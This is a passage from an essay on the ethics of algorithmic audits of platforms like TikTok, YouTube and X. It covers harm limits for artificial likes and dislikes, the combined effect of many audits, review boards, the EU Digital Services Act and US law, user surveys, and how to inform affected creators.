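If a district has 40,000 registered voters and 800 receive the leaflet, S is 2% and the gap could shrink by 4 percentage points. The experiment may proceed if M is 5% but not if M is 3%. Slough bases the rule on the worst case rather than on the average effect found in earlier studies, because the average can be small even when the effects in some places are large.

In the 2018 Colorado elections, the rule would have prohibited experiments of any size in 33 of 65 contests for the state House and two of seven for the US House. The other contests were predictable enough to allow some leaflets. The rule has the same drawback as using only popular videos. Researchers can experiment where one candidate is far ahead, but they learn less about close elections, where voters and parties may behave differently.

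Slough suggests that other fields could set limits in the same way if they can specify how an intervention leads to the outcome, allow for any plausible reaction, and state who could be affected. An audit could adapt the rule as follows. Let k be the number of interactions the audit adds to a video, and m the largest number of genuine views that one such interaction could plausibly add or take away. Let V be a cautious forecast of the video's genuine views over the same period, which it has a 95% chance of exceeding. If the researchers decide to tolerate a change of at most L, they may use the video only if

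km < LV

The table shows how many genuine views a video would need in a week if L is 1%. The three values of k correspond to the negative interactions per video in Liu and colleagues' audit, the views per video in the same audit, and the views per video in the audit of Kyrgyz children's videos.

| Interactions added to the video | If each changes at most 1 view | If each changes at most 10 views | If each changes at most 100 views |
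|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 7 | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| 118 | 11,800 | 118,000 | 1,180,000 |

The weakest part of the calculation is m. Researchers know the most that one changed mind can do in an election, because each voter has one vote, but outsiders have no such figure for a recommender system, and the answer changes a hundredfold across the table. Slough finds that if an experiment might influence every voter in a district, no contested election passes the test. Likewise, if one dislike could remove a video from everyone's recommendations, no audit that uses dislikes could pass.

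Researchers could estimate m from experiments with creators who agree to take part, and use a high figure until then. Even a rough limit lets readers see what the researchers assumed and recalculate if they disagree, which the word "minimal" does not. To calculate the limit, researchers also have to look up how many views each video gets, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

### Small harms from many audits

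A limit on each audit does not limit their combined effect. If 50 studies each add 0.1% to a video's views, together they add 5%. This could happen to creators on lists that researchers reuse. The TikTok study of comments, for example, started from a list of 1,278 American media outlets that other researchers had compiled for YouTube.

Many changes too small to notice can also matter when an outcome depends on a threshold. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook divided 61 million users into three groups and showed two of them messages encouraging people to vote. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) argues that the messages may well have changed some results, because a single vote decided some races that day, including one for the Vermont House of Representatives. Nobody can know, since the election cannot be rerun without the messages. Facebook wanted only to raise turnout,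 and almost none of the voters it influenced would have affected who won.

Recommendations have thresholds too, because a video either gets a place on a homepage or does not. Suppose that a platform stops recommending a video after every hundredth dislike until it has reviewed it, and that the creator loses 1,000 views with each pause. An auditor who adds one dislike has a 1% chance of supplying the hundredth, so the expected loss is ten views. If 100 auditors each added a dislike, the creator would lose 1,000 views, even though each auditor could truthfully say that their own dislike probably made no difference.

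Making findings reliable adds to the total. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* recommends that researchers repeat audits over long periods and on several platforms, because a single audit soon goes out of date. The advice is sound, but an audit that adds three rejections to a video every week adds 156 in a year. Anyone planning a continuous audit should apply the limit to the whole period and change the videos regularly.

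AI agents make large audits much easier to run. Pecher and colleagues used a language model to predict how their 68 TikTok accounts should react to videos, and Morosini and colleagues ran more than 16 times as many accounts on X. The X accounts saw over 200,000 posts in total. If they acted on one post in five, as instructed, they took about 40,000 actions, though some of these only opened the replies. Morosini and colleagues point out that the accounts wrote no posts, which limited their effect on other users. The effect was smaller than that of accounts that post, but likes and follows also reach other people.

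Using a model also makes it harder to predict which creators an audit will affect. A script that likes ten random videos spreads its likes across creators. In the X audit, each set of 80 accounts shared one persona, and the researchers set the model to answer as consistently as possible. If X showed the same post to all 80, they would probably all have liked it or all ignored it. Eighty likes are trivial for a presidential candidate but not for someone whose posts usually get five. Researchers could limit this effect by capping the total number of likes the accounts give each author.

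Morosini and colleagues hope to expand from 14 personas to hundreds. With 200 personas and 80 accounts for each, an audit of the same length would use 16,000 accounts and perform about 570,000 actions. At that size, it becomes harder to argue that the audit is a negligible part of the platform, particularly if several universities run one at the same time. They also consider letting the agents write posts and replies, which they acknowledge would need much more careful ethical oversight.

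Sharing between audit teams would reduce the total harm more than asking each team to be slightly more careful. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that earlier auditors often did not publish the videos they were shown or their complete code, so nobody could redo the calculations. With that material, later researchers could also have answered some new questions without adding any views. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run a standard group of agents, and many researchers could use its records. Auditors could also keep a joint register of how many interactions they plan for each channel. Someone independent would have to hold it until the audits ended, since a platform that saw it could treat those channels differently.

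### Benefits for everyone and costs for a few

Suppose an audit passes all these tests and helps millions of people a little, while a few creators lose some viewers. The total gain outweighs the total loss, but the creators don't share in the gain and had no say. If a large enough total gain could justify any loss to a few people, researchers could ruin one creator's channel to save a hundred million users a second each. Most people would reject that, so the size of each person's loss has to matter as well as the total.

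The objection is much weaker when the loss is as small as a handful of views. People impose losses this small on one another all the time, and a rule against them would also prohibit most surveys and many ordinary business decisions. Creators use platforms too, and may benefit if an audit exposes unfair recommendations. It seems reasonable to accept a loss that the creator would not notice in a normal week if the question is important and the researchers could not easily avoid the loss. But a general benefit to users should not be enough to justify the loss of a month's income.

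How researchers choose the creators also affects fairness. If they picked videos at random from a very large number, every creator would face the same tiny risk and have the same chance of benefiting from the findings. Creators might well agree to this if asked beforehand. But audits of political or extremist videos return to the same channels, and an audit of children's videos in Kyrgyz has few to choose from. The same few creators bear the risk each time, so researchers can't defend it as one that everybody shares.

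Researchers could give those creators some say. Good Authority's *Ethics and research in comparative politics* discusses political experiments that affect people who have not consented, and mentions the bioethicist Barbara Koenig's proposal that a representative body of citizens could sometimes consent on their behalf. For an audit, a panel of creators with audiences of different sizes could advise on how many dislikes are tolerable, and would probably know more about the effects of dislikes than a university does. The panel could not waive an individual creator's objection, but it would be better than having researchers guess what creators would accept. Another option is to tell people after the study.

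Researchers can inform creators afterwards with little effort by publishing a searchable list of the videos they used. A creator who had wondered about a sudden fall in views could then find a possible explanation. Messaging every creator might cause needless worry, especially if the audit gave each video only one or two views.

Small losses are harder to compensate than large ones. At the advertising rates assumed earlier for Liu and colleagues' audit, with advertisements on about a third of views, a creator who lost 100 views would lose about nine cents, far less than the administrative cost of paying her. Researchers could instead reserve part of their budget for the rare creator who suffers a serious loss, such as a suspension of advertising that the audit's accounts helped to cause. She would still have to prove the connection, which is difficult without the platform's data, but the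 people who chose to run the audit would bear at least part of the cost of a mistake.

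## Who reviews and permits these audits

Researchers seldom decide alone whether an audit goes ahead. Courts and regulators determine whether it is lawful, an ethics committee may approve it, and a conference or journal decides whether to publish it. Whether the audit is ethical is a separate question. An ethics committee reviewed the Reddit experiment before its accounts deceived anyone, and a dislike may be legal even if it makes a beginner lose her audience. An audit can also break a platform's terms and still be justified, if it exposes a serious harm while doing little harm to anyone. Ethics statements often merge these questions, for instance by citing a committee's approval in response to a concern about harm.

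### What committees and conferences ask

Review boards exist mainly to protect human subjects, so an audit that records only what a platform recommends may never go before one, or may qualify for an exemption, as Boeker and Urman's did. Even a full review can overlook creators. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, report that boards' forms typically cover scientific merit, consent, payment, recruitment and data handling. An auditor whose accounts watch strangers' videos has no participants to recruit or pay, and could truthfully complete most of such a form without mentioning creators. Straub and colleagues add that boards seldom reveal why they approved a study, so readers can't tell whether a board judged the risk to creators acceptable or was never told about it.

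Conferences can ask about harms that ethics boards leave out. The ACM Internet Measurement Conference has long told authors that approval from their institution's ethics body is necessary but not sufficient. The USENIX Security Symposium required papers for its 2025 meeting to discuss ethics, and the social media conference ICWSM has authors complete a checklist that covers possible negative effects on society. These rules make authors write about ethics, but an auditor could probably satisfy them without reporting how many artificial interactions the most affected video received or whether anyone checked that withdrawn likes had disappeared.

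### Thirty-six risks and 68 accounts

Pecher and colleagues tested whether TikTok steers users towards polarising topics in an audit that ran in September 2025 and January 2026. An ethics committee at their institute in Slovakia had approved the wider project in December 2024. The researchers also took part in four workshops with ethics and legal experts, which identified 36 potential risks of auditing algorithms. They rated each risk for exposure, likelihood and severity, and looked for countermeasures.

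The 68 accounts simulated people with an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, most of them on one side of the issue. Each account searched for phrases on its topic, then watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them. The published procedure implies about 3,400 likes and as many bookmarks in this preparatory phase. Eight accounts posed as opponents of vaccination and gave about 300 of those likes to anti-vaccine videos. Over the next 9 to 15 days, the accounts liked thousands more videos in their feeds.

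Pecher and colleagues list inflated view and like counts among the most important risks, those with high likelihood and severity. Their two precautions were to run few accounts and to collect only public metadata. Running few accounts limits the total number of interactions but not the number that one video receives. Accounts with the same topic and opinion used the same search phrases and looked only at the first 51 results, so several may have liked the same video. Collecting only public metadata protects privacy but has no effect on public counts, which rise with each like whatever the researchers record.

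The researchers do not report reversing the accounts' actions. TikTok banned very few of the accounts, so they could presumably have logged in again and withdrawn most of the likes. Several of them had worked on *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, which promised to reverse whatever it could, and they may have done the same here without mentioning it. Withdrawing the likes on anti-vaccine videos would have been especially worthwhile, since a higher count can make a false claim look more widely accepted.

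The workshops are still a better model than a standard form, because they made the researchers consider effects on people outside the study. Publishing all 36 risks with their ratings would let other auditors reuse the work, and would show how the group judged harm to individual creators.

### Whether European law permits breaking a platform's terms

Breaking TikTok's terms was another risk. Pecher and colleagues write that Article 40(12) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) permits researchers to break them if the research concerns systemic risks. Other auditors have relied on the same provision.

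The DSA imposes its strictest duties on platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces Article 40(12), which requires these platforms to "give access without undue delay to data" that is "publicly accessible in their online interface". To qualify for access, researchers must be trying to understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use only the data their research requires.

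The provision does not mention fake accounts, views or likes. The legal scholar Daphne Keller points out in *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) that it also does not mention scraping, the automated collection of what a website displays. The Commission settled its own position on scraping in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data. It rejected X's argument that the DSA leaves platforms free to prohibit scraping (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025). Marsh and Seiling explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) that, on the Commission's reading, eligible researchers need not live in the EU, belong to an institution or ask the platform's permission before they scrape. If the platform blocks them, they may then have to show that they qualify.

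In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures, which gave the company six months to act. X will state in its terms that they do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, caution that this lifts a ban but gives researchers no right to scrape, so X might still use technical barriers. The fine is still in dispute. In September 2026 the US government announced that it would join the attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, writes that case law has not yet settled how the DSA relates to national laws, or whether individuals can enforce it in court.

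Article 40(12) concerns data collection, and commentators differ on whether it covers automated accounts. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that scraping with such accounts can fall within it. They have a good practical reason, because platforms' official research services are incomplete. For *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), researchers recorded the posts Instagram showed their automated accounts during two elections, then looked for them in Meta's service. The service's minimum follower requirement alone excluded 49.35% of them. By contrast, *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) lists sock puppets among the precarious practices that Article 40 replaced. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes Article 40(12) in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* as a way to apply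 to a platform for public data. On that reading, the provision offers an alternative to automated accounts but does not authorise their use.

The best argument for Pecher and colleagues' claim is that a recommender can personalise a feed only after the account has generated some activity. A right to collect the feed would be of little use if researchers could not build a viewing history. This is a plausible defence of watching videos, but a weaker one of liking and bookmarking them, since the TikTok audit of comment sections was done without either. Liking also differs in kind from scraping, because it changes what the platform displays and stores, while scraping copies it.

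Pecher and colleagues ran their accounts as American users and acknowledge that the results may not apply elsewhere. The Commission accepts research on other regions if it improves the understanding of risks in the EU, but the paper does not explain how this audit would do so.

The claim therefore goes further than the wording of Article 40(12) clearly supports, although a court might one day accept it. Even then, the ethical questions would remain. Keller argues in *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (2025) that regulators should weigh competing interests through the DSA's requirement that research be necessary and proportionate. An auditor who relied on Article 40(12) to defend 3,400 likes might then have to explain why fewer would not have been enough. Permission to break TikTok's terms would settle a dispute with TikTok, but not the question of what the auditor owes to creators.

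The DSA also provides for a type of audit that could avoid this problem. Large platforms must pay for yearly independent checks of their compliance and give the auditors access to their algorithmic systems, including testing environments, as Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* A testing environment could serve the same purpose as the closed copy that Morosini and colleagues suggest. But Bekavac and Palmieri find that these auditors have so far mostly checked procedures.

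### Anti-hacking and anti-fraud law in the United States

American auditors long worried most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors could have argued that anyone who broke a website's terms lacked authorisation. Christian Sandvig and other researchers went to court over fictitious accounts on employment sites. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a site's terms in this way was not a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had to fear prosecution. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not stop a platform from banning accounts or suing for breach of contract.

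The risk of prosecution for hacking has since fallen further. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. A recommendation audit may not count as security research, so auditors probably gain more from the court's decision than from the policy.

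Fraud is a separate problem. The paper grew out of a planned study in which researchers would have given age-verification systems false information to see how the systems responded. The researchers found that anti-fraud laws were a greater obstacle than the anti-hacking law. They define deception as a false or misleading statement, such as one about identity or motives, made to a person or a computer system to learn something or gain access. An automated account with an invented name and age fits that definition.

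Deception is not always fraud. According to the paper, the legal question is "significantly deeper" than earlier writers on phishing research suggested when they argued that researchers are safe because they do not intend to take advantage of anyone. Money is likely to matter. Researchers whose automated accounts watch free videos take nothing from the people they deceive, but they would be in a much weaker position if they kept advertising income from the artificial views they generated.

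Legal risk also influences approval. Keller writes that one threatening letter can force American researchers to abandon a project, and that legal uncertainty often stops universities from approving research at all. A university may therefore refuse an audit only because it fears a lawsuit, or approve one because its lawyers are satisfied, even if nobody asked about creators.

### What social media users think

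Straub and colleagues proposed asking the people who use the platforms. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to survey 499 Americans aged 18 to 78 who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. About two-thirds thought that academics had created fake accounts for experiments.

The participants then rated four published experiments on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). They generally found the experiments somewhat acceptable, though liberals rated them about 0.37 points higher than conservatives did. Finally, they judged how important nine features of a study were to their level of concern. The most important was whether the people being studied knew about the study, which 38.3% called extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the type of data and 16.1% for the number of users studied. Participants cared less about whether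 a person or an automated account carried out the experiment.

These results only partly support the claim in Straub's later letter that many users find bots ethically troubling. The evidence on transparency is stronger, although the letter's "nearly 40%" appears to be the share who rated awareness extremely important, a rating participants could also give to other features.

The survey also asked about experiments on users, in which researchers sent messages, replied to posts or encouraged people to follow particular sources. Someone who dislikes receiving a message from a bot may not mind a bot watching a video. The sample was not representative of the public, and the survey did not ask creators how they would feel about artificial dislikes. The survey still suggests that auditors who stress how few people they affect are not addressing what users care about most.

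### Telling creators before or after

If people mainly want to know about the research, researchers could tell them. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) considers a strict rule that would allow research bots only where people are aware of them, and suggests continuing public dialogue about experiments as another possibility. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining a study afterwards when advance notice might distort it.

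Advance notice to individual creators could distort an audit. A creator might delete a video being studied, ask fans to watch it or alert the platform, whose staff could then look for the accounts. A general announcement carries less risk. A university could state on its website that it will run a certain number of automated accounts on YouTube during the year and name a contact, without identifying the accounts or videos. This would take almost no effort, but few creators would see it.

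The announcement could also let creators exclude their channels. That would be fair to someone with a small cooking channel, but it would also let the owners of extremist channels withdraw from research on extremism. Keller reports a similar objection to letting users keep their posts out of DSA research, since bad actors would be among those who opted out. Researchers could reasonably honour every request unless the research question depends on that channel.

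Contacting everyone afterwards would take a lot of time, mostly from the creators. Boeker and Urman recorded posts by 21,278 creators. If each had spent five minutes reading a message about the audit, that would have taken them about 1,770 hours in total. The accounts had only scrolled past most of their posts, so the notice could easily have been a greater burden than the audit. Individual messages make more sense for the few creators whose videos received more interactions than a preset limit, or whose channels received an unusual number of dislikes.

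For the others, a public record is enough. Similarly, European data protection law normally requires researchers who obtain personal data indirectly to inform the people concerned, but it allows a public notice instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

The record needs care, because a downloadable list of "Alt-Right" or "anti-vaccine" videos could expose creators to abuse, and some of the labels will be wrong. Keller notes that the median YouTube video has 39 views, so many people who post publicly expect hardly anyone to watch. A page where a creator can look up one channel at a time would reveal less than a full list, and it would not have to show the label.

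The record also has to appear soon enough to be useful. Liu and colleagues' paper appeared more than a year after their audit, probably too late for a creator to mention the audit in an appeal against a YouTube penalty. Researchers could open the search page as soon as they finish collecting data, when disclosure can no longer affect the results.
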